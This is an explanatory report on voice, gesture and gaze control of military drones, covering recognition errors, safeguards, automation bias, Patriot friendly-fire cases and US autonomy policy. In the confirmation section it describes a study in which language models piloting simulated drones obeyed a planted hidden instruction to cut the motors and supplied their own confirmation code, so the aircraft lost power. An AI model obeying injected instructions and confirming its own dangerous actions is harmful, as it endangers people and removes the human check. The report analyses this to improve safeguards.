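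*A Multimodal Interface for Real-Time Soldier-Robot Teaming*, by Barber, Howard and Walter, describes a sensor glove for commanding a ground robot. In earlier versions, the bend sensors could extend past the fingertips of people with small hands and get pinched when the wearer made a fist. The newer glove leaves the fingertips bare so that the wearer can also use a touchscreen, but this would expose them to the cold in an Arctic winter.

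Chen and colleagues describe a US Army demonstration, run in simulated and virtual environments, in which soldiers controlled armed ground vehicles. It suggested that one soldier could manage several vehicles in calm conditions but only one during an attack. This is evidence about workload rather than recognition errors, but it suggests that operators will give their most hurried commands when they have the least time to correct them.

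Abioye's participants spoke in a laboratory, and Ameri and colleagues used synthetic voices. Neither study's error rates reflect the effects of vibration, gloves, combat stress or high acceleration, so they can't be used as estimates for a drone operator in a moving vehicle or a fighter cockpit.

### What changed in flight

Testing gesture control on a flying drone can reveal faults that a desk test misses. *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* tested seven hand gestures through the camera of an 87-gram drone hovering indoors. The software identified each command but did not send it, so the drone stayed in place. The software classified 85.0% of the video frames correctly, well below the near-perfect scores from the easiest tests on recorded images.

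The software recognised "back" in only 33.6% of frames, far below the average for all gestures, and read it as "left" in 33% and "right" in 30%. All three gestures use a closed fist. "Left" adds an extended little finger, "right" adds an extended thumb, and "back" adds neither, so a small error in locating a finger turns one command into another. The camera detected a hand in 98.6% of frames, so most of the errors came from mistaking one gesture for another. Making the gestures more distinct might reduce errors more than improving the classifier would.

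### Does a second channel make errors safer?

Suppose one channel is wrong 10% of the time and another 5%, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of trials, exactly one is right in 14%, and both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. A system that acts only when the channels agree would therefore reject about one command in seven, but it would carry out a wrong command in at most 0.5% of trials, compared with 5% for the better channel alone.

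The calculation changes if both channels can fail from the same cause, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose that a shared cause makes both channels report the same wrong command in 3% of trials, and that the original error rates apply to the rest.

| Outcome | Independent errors | With a shared cause in 3% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 85.5% | 82.9% |
| Only one right | 14.0% | 13.6% |
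| Both wrong | 0.5% | 3.5% |

The two recognisers can now agree on the same wrong command in up to about 3.5% of cases, seven times as often as before. The figure is closer to 3% if there are many possible commands, because two unrelated errors will then rarely match. In either case, the shared cause accounts for nearly all of these wrong agreements, so making either recogniser more accurate in ordinary conditions would hardly help.

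The better channel alone would be wrong in about 7.9% of these trials, so requiring the channels to agree is still worthwhile. But it now cuts wrong commands by a little more than half instead of 90%.

Software can also be a shared cause. In the gesture study, the drone accepted commands only when it recognised its operator's face. When the face detector lost the operator, the software kept using the face's last known position for up to two seconds, both to choose the flight mode and to check identity, so the identity check often examined a piece of wall. After the researchers limited the identity check to recent detections, the share of frames in which it recognised the operator rose from 41% to 68%.

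The operator can also cause errors in both channels at once. An operator who confuses drone 2 with drone 3 will look at the wrong drone and say its number, so the two channels will agree despite the mistake.

#### Choosing a channel instead of requiring agreement

A second channel can also reduce missed commands if the operator can choose between the two. Chojecki, Strazdas and colleagues tested this in *Assessing the Value of Multimodal Interfaces* (2023), using a workstation for inspecting welds on a car part. Twenty-two people recorded defects by speaking, touching buttons projected on a table, or touching buttons projected on the part itself. They then repeated the task with all three methods available.

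The researchers counted an input as a malfunction if it took more than 5 seconds, usually because the system had not registered it. Malfunctions occurred in 8.4% of inputs with speech, 6.3% on the part, 4.9% on the table, and 2.7% with all three available. On average, users made wrong inputs less than 1% of the time.

When free to choose, people used the table for 58% of inputs, speech for 24% and the part for 18%. If each method had failed as often as it did alone, the malfunction rate for this mix would have been about 6%, more than twice the actual rate. People may have picked the method that suited the moment, or switched quickly when one failed. Practice may also explain the gap, because everyone used the combination last. Chojecki and colleagues found no significant effect of order on completion times, which makes practice a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

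### How little a small test proves

If a system makes no errors in 300 independent trials, its true error rate could still be about 1%. With an error rate of *p*, the chance of 300 correct results in a row is *(1 − p)³⁰⁰*. This falls to 5% when *p* is 0.00994, so at 95% confidence we can rule out only rates above about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free trials gives approximately the same limit. Showing that a weapon interface misreads fewer than one order in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 trials without an error.

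The trials also have to be independent, and in many published counts they are not. *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* reports in-flight accuracy both by video frame and by gesture. The 95% confidence interval by frame is 84.0% to 86.0%, but frames a fraction of a second apart show the hand in nearly the same pose, and the operator made only 42 separate gestures. By gesture, accuracy was 90.5%, with an interval of 77.9% to 96.2%. The second interval is a fairer guide to the uncertainty, though it applies to only one person.

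Repeated trials are also a poor way to test a fixed rule. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* reports 110 trials in which language models flying simulated drones were given missions that would breach a geofence, a boundary the aircraft must not cross. The models declined in 48 trials, and the server between the model and the drone blocked the command in the other 62. If those 62 blocked commands were treated as a random sample, they would still be consistent with a failure rate of almost 5%. Stronger evidence comes from the server's design: it compares every target with the boundary using ordinary code, which engineers can inspect and test on edge cases.

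### Keeping stray signals out

The easiest way to prevent misread commands is to keep stray input from reaching the recogniser. In Barber and colleagues' system, the soldier makes a fist to begin most gestures and opens the hand to end them, so the software ignores other arm movements. Like Park and Geng's drone system, it also requires a call sign and rejects orders that don't fit the robot's current state. It discards low-confidence results too. These checks add little delay. Classifying speech took a median of 6.5 milliseconds after the speaker finished, while turning the words into a robot command took 560 milliseconds.

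Chojecki and colleagues' system rejected speech if the speaker's head was turned more than 20 degrees away from the work, or if the voice came from more than 30 degrees to the side. In a test with 13 people, it got the direction wrong for 7% of phrases spoken from the side, and it wrongly classified people looking away as facing the work in 23% of cases. It also rejected 6% of genuine commands. A similar filter could help in a vehicle where the operator talks to the crew as well as to the drones, although crew members sitting close together would be harder to tell apart.

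The face check on the small drone had a more serious drawback. On still images, it could keep the rates of rejecting the operator and accepting a stranger both down to 0.32%. In flight, with the same threshold, it rejected the operator in 7.3% of frames. A stricter threshold kept all strangers out but raised this to 35.1%. Withdrawing permission only after three poor frames in a row lowered it to 19.3%, but the drone then accepted strangers in 5.6% of their frames.

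Even with a perfect face check, the software could still accept a bystander's gesture as a command while the operator is in view, because it doesn't establish whose hand it is tracking.

### One order towards rising ground

Some wrong commands will get past every filter, so a further check can test whether the resulting movement is safe. In *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs*, published in July 2026, Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues treat each order as a request for a movement, which the drone may shorten or refuse. For instance, "Go right" can move the drone by at most one metre.

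Suppose a drone hovers 3 metres above a slope that rises by one metre for every metre to the operator's right. The drone must stay at least 2.4 metres above the ground. The numbers are hypothetical, but the steps are those of the model:

1. **Interpret.** The software matches the sound to "go right" and checks that its confidence is above a threshold. If not, nothing happens.
2. **Validate.** It plans a one-metre move and compares the path with a terrain map. The move would leave only 2 metres of clearance, so it fails the check.
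3. **Constrain.** The software shortens the path until it is safe, in this case to 0.6 metres. If no length were safe, it would refuse the order.
4. **Execute.** The drone flies the shortened path.
5. **Monitor.** During the move, the software keeps checking the distance to the ground and to other drones.
6. **Complete or abort.** The drone finishes the move, or stops and hovers if it is about to break a limit. It can then return to its starting point once that is safe.

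This sequence protects the drone even when the operator has misjudged the slope, but it is much less useful against substitution, where the software mistakes one command for another. If it mistakes another command for "go left" and the ground falls away in that direction, the path passes every check and the drone flies a full metre the wrong way.

The model also keeps the drone within a limited space, for example 5 metres from an anchor point. But the anchor moves with each new command, so ten consecutive orders to go right could take the drone 10 metres without ever reaching the 5-metre limit.

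Nelson and colleagues have tested the model only on a simulated drone, which stopped or shortened its movement when they introduced obstacles. They have not yet accounted for wind, satellite-navigation errors or communication delays, any of which could make the calculation wrong. If the drone in the example were 2 metres closer to the slope than calculated, its real clearance after the move would be 0.4 metres.

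### Comparing the other safeguards

Designers can combine this kind of check with several others. The time costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back: the system repeats the order and waits for approval | Misheard words, if the operator listens | Orders that the operator got wrong | A few seconds per order |
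| Confirmation through a second channel, such as a button | Misheard orders, including a misheard "confirm" | Causes that affect both channels | About a second, if a hand is free |
| Confidence threshold | Doubtful signals | Confident mistakes | None for accepted orders; a repetition for refused ones |
| Undo | Reversible errors that the operator notices | Collisions and weapon releases | None beforehand; the time to reverse the action afterwards |
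| Manual fallback | Failure of the recogniser | Failure of the radio link | The time to take over |
| Lost-link rule | Loss of contact | Wrong orders that the drone already has | None for the operator, but it may end the mission |

#### Who gives the confirmation?

A confirmation is useful only if it comes from someone who can recognise the mistake. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, the server responded to dangerous commands, such as cutting the motors in flight, by sending the language model an "are you sure?" message and a one-time code. No person saw the message. When the researchers planted a hidden instruction to cut the motors in the model's input, models that followed it returned the code, and the simulated aircraft lost power. This happened with a large model and a small one. A person pressing a physical button would have been a real second check, provided the screen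 showed what the button would do.

Confidence thresholds have a similar weakness when the same model interprets the order and rates its own confidence. Ameri and colleagues wanted the rate of wrongly executed critical commands, such as an unintended "abort" or "land", to approach zero. It was 7.4% with clean sound and 15.3% with noise. Without instructions to correct likely mishearings, the rates were 32.0% and 41.4%. The test was deliberately harsh, since it turned 5% of harmless commands into critical ones. It also used no human operators, so the figures probably describe errors before human confirmation, but the person confirming would still have many errors to catch.

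#### Should an emergency order wait?

Designers disagree about whether emergency orders need confirmation. Ameri and colleagues would require it for "abort" even when the software's confidence is high, to avoid ending a mission by mistake. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, an emergency order to land or return needs no confirmation, because a delay could result in the loss of the aircraft. If the drone's position data are out of date, the server rejects orders that start a movement but allows those that recover the aircraft.

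A reasonable compromise is to act immediately on the part of the order that is easiest to undo. If the system detects something like "abort", a multirotor could hover, or a fixed-wing drone could circle, and the system could then prompt the operator to choose between landing, returning and continuing. A false alarm would delay the drone by a few seconds, and a genuine emergency order would take effect without waiting for a reply. This wouldn't suit every situation, since a drone hovering under fire is an easy target.

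#### When the operator takes over, or the link fails

Manual fallback works best if the autopilot stays on. In a study by Abioye, people guided a simulated drone along a short course in an average of 256 seconds with an ordinary joystick, 179 seconds with speech and gestures, and 63 seconds with a keyboard. The keyboard had the same automatic help with height and position as the speech and gesture system. Accuracy was about 96% with the keyboard and with speech and gestures, and 71% with the joystick. An operator whose voice control fails should therefore get simple buttons first, and direct steering only if the automation has also failed.

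Controls on the ground can't help if the drone doesn't receive the signal. In *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control*, the link worked well during a ground test in a university building with many wireless access points. During flight in the same room, it had to reconnect 48 times, and an emergency stop failed. The drone therefore needs its own rule for lost contact, such as hovering, landing or returning.

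A drone can also continue its mission when a link fails. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, a simulated drone completed a 38-minute flight even though the program that had started it lost contact with the server for four minutes. The server held the flight plan and kept monitoring the flight. The test did not show what would happen if the aircraft lost its own radio link. Continuing may be best for a survey flight, but if a drone has permission to attack, it would be safer for that permission to expire, because the operator can't withdraw it while the link is down.

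### Why a safe flight can still reach an unlawful target

Nelson and colleagues designed their checks for flight safety, not for weapons. The checks allow a movement if it keeps enough distance from the ground, stays clear of other drones, stays within limits on speed and distance, and is based on sufficiently reliable data. The calculation uses the planned path, the drone's state, the terrain, the neighbouring drones and several confidence values, but no description of a target.

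If the vehicle at the end of the path were an ambulance instead of a rocket launcher, and nothing else changed, the safety check would receive the same inputs and give the same result. A more accurate terrain map or speech recogniser would not change this. A high confidence value for "engage vehicle two" means that the software probably understood the words, but it is no evidence of what vehicle two is.

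A geofence can enforce some legal limits if people enter them in advance, for example by closing the area around a hospital to attacks. It can't detect that fighters have left a building or that a family has just entered it. Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the target is, how people are using it at that moment, and how much civilian harm the attacker should expect compared with the military gain. An attack can therefore be unlawful even if the drone stays clear of the ground, avoids other aircraft and carries out its order exactly.

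## Does approving an action through the interface amount to human judgement?

Approving an action through the interface does not by itself amount to human judgement. The system can transmit a command correctly even if the operator did not know what the target was, did not have time to check, or was not free to refuse.

An operator may also study a target carefully and make a sound decision, only for the software to misrecognise the spoken order. Read-backs and confidence thresholds help with recognition errors but do little about a badly considered order.

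### What an informed decision needs

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for holding the person who oversees an automated system morally responsible for a crash. The person must understand why the crash is happening and how to prevent it, and must have caused or contributed to it. For an operator who has to approve a strike, these conditions amount to five practical needs.

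| The operator needs | For example | How an interface can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | Current video of the target and its surroundings | It shows the label "enemy vehicle" without the picture behind it |
| Understanding of the system's limits | Knowing which vehicles the software tends to confuse | It shows a score of 0.9 in fog exactly as it does in clear weather |
| Time | Long enough to check the evidence | The countdown starts while the operator is busy with another drone |
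| Alternatives | Waiting, looking again, asking a commander | It offers only "approve" and "dismiss" |
| Power to refuse or stop | A refusal that keeps the weapon from firing | The weapon fires unless the operator objects in time |

Operators need both useful information and enough time to assess it. An extra minute with only a label, or three seconds with good video, is of little use to them.

A single approval can also cover several decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists three for which militaries are introducing AI: choosing the target, choosing the kind of force, and weighing the likely civilian harm. An operator who has checked only the choice of target may be accepting the software's output on the other two without noticing.

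### Two friendly-fire cases

Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, shows what can happen when people have formal control without these conditions. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three people.

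The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. The Patriot crew's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic identification request and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

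Given what was on the screen, this was an understandable decision. The trouble lay in how the symbol got there and what the crew couldn't see:

- **Classification:** The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so they were very broad. The Tornado's descent towards its base matched them.
- **Identification:** The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second identification method, which all coalition aircraft were using.
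- **Communications:** The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- **Training:** The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting was therefore the option most likely to save the aircraft, but their training discouraged it.

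Commanders then added a human check by keeping the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this check failed. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

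Nobody misheard that order, and a voice interface with perfect speech recognition would have passed it on unchanged. According to Hawley, the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the heat of the moment. A display reading "this will fire at the incoming track" would have been much more useful than one showing only whether a launcher was ready.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, thought this unfair and accused the board of hindsight bias. His account is not neutral, because he had warned against relying on automatic mode since the early 1990s, but the British inquiry's findings on training support it. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* also reports that the crews did what they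 had been trained to do. The Army laboratory that reviewed the cases recommended designing the automation around effective operator control and reconsidering how much expertise the job requires.

Hawley has also written that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system" (quoted by Breaking Defense). That may overstate the Tornado case, since the crew did have a decision to make. It fits the second case better, because the officer didn't realise the order would start an attack.

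### How often do people accept wrong advice?

The Patriot cases don't show how common such mistakes are, because investigators study accidents, not the many times an operator correctly overrules a machine. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, give a better idea.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they could then change their answer after seeing a recommendation, sometimes a wrong one, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst.

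The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets changed to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for civilians. These estimates adjust for differences such as practice scores and experience with AI. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, but the description made almost no difference to civilians.

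This supports the idea that trained people can resist bad advice, although the experiment can't show that military training was the reason. The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the civilians' 52%.

Kahn and colleagues report that distrust was the bigger problem in both groups, which rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is probably misleading. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and the AI should have advised them in four-ninths of these, or about 524. The published analysis has 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept that answer would then count as rejecting correct advice.

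The same counting would understate automation bias, since people whose first answer was already wrong could not switch to the AI's wrong answer. It would understate the bias more for civilians, because they made more mistakes, so the cadets' advantage would probably remain after correcting for this.

An operator's distrust of a system can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

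#### Who is checking, and what they see first

Other research suggests that automation bias depends on the people and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with little reason to care about the result, such as people paid to guess whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. Studies that did find bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it.

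A drone operator is more like the experts, but expertise does not fully protect against automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that interfaces contribute to this bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Reliability can also make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the software is nearly always right, operators get little practice at finding its mistakes.

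Explanations are not a reliable solution either. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and others in which explanations from an AI made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether right or wrong. The explanations didn't make the person and AI together more accurate than showing only the AI's answer and confidence did.

Whether operators form their own judgement before seeing the software's advice may matter more. In the West Point experiment, people had to identify the aircraft before they saw any advice, so they had an opinion to compare it with. In a system like HADRON, the software may label a vehicle "enemy" before the operator has looked at it. Designers could hide the label until the operator has identified the vehicle, at least for possible targets. This would take a few seconds each time, and none of these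 studies tested whether it reduces errors in drone control.

### One button or several

Faas and colleagues tested what happens when software narrows the operator's choices. They had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Participants watched a video of each flight and then had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. Everyone saw six actions, but the AI left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group.

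People with only one available action chose faster and more accurately than everyone else. But in the nine emergencies used to measure accuracy, the AI always left the right action available, so these people could make a mistake only by rejecting it or failing to answer. The result shows that following an AI works well when it is always right, but we can infer little from it about how well people would catch an AI's mistakes.

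In the tenth emergency, every action led to a crash. Afterwards, people who had only one available action felt less responsible than those who had two, four or six, and these three groups did not differ significantly. A single alternative therefore seems to have been enough to make people feel responsible. Faas and colleagues warn designers against exploiting this with pseudo-choices, such as one sensible action and one obviously bad one. An operator might then feel responsible, and take the blame, without having had any real influence.

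People hardly ever rejected every action. The paper gives the total as 44 in one place, but its figures for the four groups add up to 50. Both are less than 2% of decisions. The researchers think people avoided rejecting everything because it couldn't save the drone. A strike is different because refusing to fire is often a good outcome. An interface that offers only "approve" and "dismiss" can therefore give an operator a real choice, provided dismissing the proposal stops the attack and the operator has enough information to choose.

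### What time pressure does

The evidence is mixed on whether hurried operators rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, cites one study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less.

In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), participants in a driving simulator knew how accurate the automated driving system was and had a fixed time to decide whether to take over. With less time, their choices moved further from the best strategy. The results suggest that some followed the system's recommendations more closely, while others became too cautious.

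They still answered quickly, taking 0.45 seconds on average when the limit was half a second. An operator who always meets the deadline may therefore have learned only to answer fast.

This is a problem for any rule that sets a minimum time. A five-second minimum, for example, would rule out instant approval, but it is less time than Faas and colleagues gave people to choose from a short list, and a small fraction of the minute the Patriot crew had. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but it would not be enough to find out whether an aircraft's identification equipment is broken.

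### Sixty proposals an hour

Suppose an AI proposes 60 actions an hour to one operator. An operator who does nothing else has an average of one minute for each proposal. If radio calls and checks on the drones take up 15 minutes of the hour, the average falls to 45 seconds.

Suppose also that entering a decision takes 5 seconds by touch and 2 seconds by speech.

| Input | Proposals per hour | Time per proposal | Entering the decision | Left to consider it |
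|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | 60 | 45 seconds | 5 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Speech | 60 | 45 seconds | 2 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Speech | 90 | 30 seconds | 2 seconds | 28 seconds |

Speech shortens only the time spent expressing the decision, which gives the operator three more seconds to think. If a commander notices the faster answers and raises the rate to 90 proposals an hour, the operator has 12 seconds less to think than with touch at the original rate.

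The averages also apply only if proposals arrive evenly. If three arrive at once and each expires after a minute, the operator has about 20 seconds for each, even if no others arrive that hour.

Suppose instead that a careful check takes three minutes. One operator could check 15 proposals in the 45 minutes available, so 60 would require four operators. Alternatively, one operator could handle all 60 by checking harmless actions more quickly. If 55 of the 60 proposals only move a camera or adjust a route, and each takes 10 seconds to check, the operator has about seven minutes for each of the other five.

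If 5% of the 60 proposals an hour are wrong, the operator has to catch three an hour. An operator who accepted 8.3% of the wrong ones, as the cadets did, would approve a wrong action about once every four hours, or about once every two hours at the civilians' rate of 18.2%. These figures are only an illustration, because a tired operator who sees the AI's answer first could do much worse, and one with better evidence could do much better.

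Armies are already using AI to handle more targets with fewer people. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to help find and process targets, and according to an account cited by Kahn and colleagues, 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If both groups handled the same number of targets, the smaller one would have about a hundredth of the staff time for each. Much of the reduction in staff may come from using software to search files and pass on messages, which it can do without any loss of judgement, but far fewer people are left to notice that something is wrong.

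#### Where the saved time goes

There is a good case for quicker, hands-free input. Participants in Dudek and Schulte's fighter simulator mostly chose voice, even though the touchscreen was faster. If speaking disturbs a pilot's other work less, it may leave more attention for the decision. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024) describes a similar argument for autonomy in general, which armed forces see as a way to relieve operators who would otherwise have too many machines to manage.

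The same review also lists faster operations as a reason for adopting autonomy. The two goals compete for the same saved time. In a war, forces will often be under pressure to choose speed, because the enemy may be speeding up too. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues more generally that limits which only make American forces slower and more vulnerable could do more harm than good.

Whether faster input improves judgement therefore depends mainly on the commander, who sets the workload. If an interface saves three seconds of tapping, the commander decides whether the operator can use that time to think. Making approval effortless may also remove a pause in which the operator could have reconsidered. None of these experiments measured whether speech or gaze input has this effect.

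### The September 2026 hearing

Witnesses raised similar concerns with US lawmakers on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

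*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports testimony to a commission by Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Mysyshyn said. Mysyshyn questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it caused harm, and said that in many scenarios the person making the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. Mysyshyn cited Ukraine as an example of AI cutting decision times from hours to minutes.

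According to Oliverio, the witnesses as a group also claimed that AI can influence the decisions that lead to a strike while a person remains formally responsible for the final decision.

The Tornado case supports Mysyshyn's point about information and time. The move from hours to minutes is weaker evidence, because some of those hours may have been spent waiting for messages. The cadets' results suggest that trained people can catch many errors when the evidence is clear and takes seconds to check. These experiments did not test the harder case of a soldier supervising several systems with incomplete evidence.

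The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* raises the possibility that the human safeguard exists in name only because there are more targets than any operator can review. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that an AI's request to approve or veto a particular strike comes far too late in the process. The Small Wars Journal article asks which missions need approval in real time and which could lawfully run within limits a commander sets beforehand.

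Deciding earlier gives people more time and lets them consult others, but they know less about the situation. A commander who authorises attacks on vehicles along a road at noon can't know that a bus will break down there at two, so a person or a system still has to detect the bus.

### Can a record prove that someone considered the target?

An interface that tracks gaze and speech could store both with every approval, so an investigator could later check, for example, that the operator looked at the target for 12 seconds and said "confirm". Neither record would prove that the operator understood what the target was. After hundreds of approvals, operators may say "confirm" as automatically as people click "OK" on a computer.

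These records are better evidence that an operator did not consider a target than that they did. If an operator approved a strike 0.8 seconds after the proposal appeared, or never looked at the part of the screen with the video, they can hardly have examined the evidence on the screen. Even then, an investigator would have to rule out a tracking error and check whether the operator had seen the target earlier or heard about it over the radio.

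The share of proposals an operator approves is also hard to interpret. Someone who approves 59 out of 60 may be approving almost everything by habit, or may have caught the only mistake. We can't tell which without knowing how many proposals were wrong.

Asking operators for a reason gives better evidence of judgement than asking them only to confirm. Faas and colleagues asked participants to explain each decision, and the answers showed that most had understood the situation, even though many found the task difficult. An interface could similarly require a drone operator to say "rocket launcher, no civilians in view" instead of "confirm". This would take longer, and a busy operator could learn to repeat a stock phrase, but an investigator could at least compare the stated reason with the video.

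A stronger test is to insert wrong proposals during training and see whether the operator rejects them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* stresses that such a test must measure both whether the operator catches the AI's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone. Suppose an exercise has 200 proposals, 20 of them wrong. An operator who rejects all 20 but also rejects 90 of the 180 correct ones is cautious but not very discerning. An operator who rejects 18 wrong ones and 5 correct ones is using the evidence much better. The exercise would show what that person can do at that tempo with that display, but it could not prove that they considered a particular target on a particular day.

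## What do rules on autonomous weapons require of the interface?

As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so none sets requirements for the screens and controls that direct them. The general laws of war still require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions beforehand. These duties fall on people and states whatever equipment they use, which leaves interface design mostly to national policy.

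### American policy

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human input once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

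A new version of the directive is overdue. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), set a 90-day deadline, which passed on 3 September. The Pentagon had not released the new text by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), and doesn't appear to have done so since.

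The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what will change. It requires military AI to be controllable and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That definition would cover both a system whose operator approves every shot and one whose operator steps in only after something has gone wrong.

#### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The 2023 directive requires designers to ensure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and American officials have described the word as deliberately flexible. A crew defending a ship against a salvo of missiles has seconds to act, while a staff planning a strike on a building may have days, so one fixed standard wouldn't suit both. But this flexibility makes it hard to prove that any given weapon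 falls short.

Under this phrase, a commander could exercise judgement in advance, by choosing the weapon, the area and the time. It does not require a person to approve each shot.

The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example by clearly showing which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The Patriot display in the F/A-18 case would probably fail this standard, because it did not make clear that a ready launcher would fire by itself.

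Several other provisions bear on gaze and voice control:

- **Failures:** Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The directive's list of causes includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out, so a misheard order would count.
- **Testing:** The weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. A speech recogniser tested only in a quiet room would not satisfy this.
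- **Training:** The armed services must certify that operators have had training in what the system can do, and must periodically check that operators understand its limits.
- **Transparency:** Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that this requirement was new in 2023 and connects it with the spread of deep learning.

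#### What the directive leaves out

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed drones. It therefore doesn't cover a reconnaissance drone that labels vehicles "enemy", even if someone later attacks a vehicle because of the label.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. That list doesn't include the interface, so the Pentagon could arguably replace a touchscreen with voice control without a new review, unless it regarded the speech software as one of the weapon's algorithms. It would still have to test the change.

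Supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden attacks are exempt from this review but must still meet the interface requirements. A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to fit the exemption, so the type of system that shot down the F/A-18 could go unreviewed.

These rules are all Pentagon policy, which the department can rewrite or, in some cases, waive. The U.S. Congress's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* contains legislative text on notifying lawmakers of such waivers.

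### The negotiations in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" but left open whether that instrument would be binding (CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 2025).

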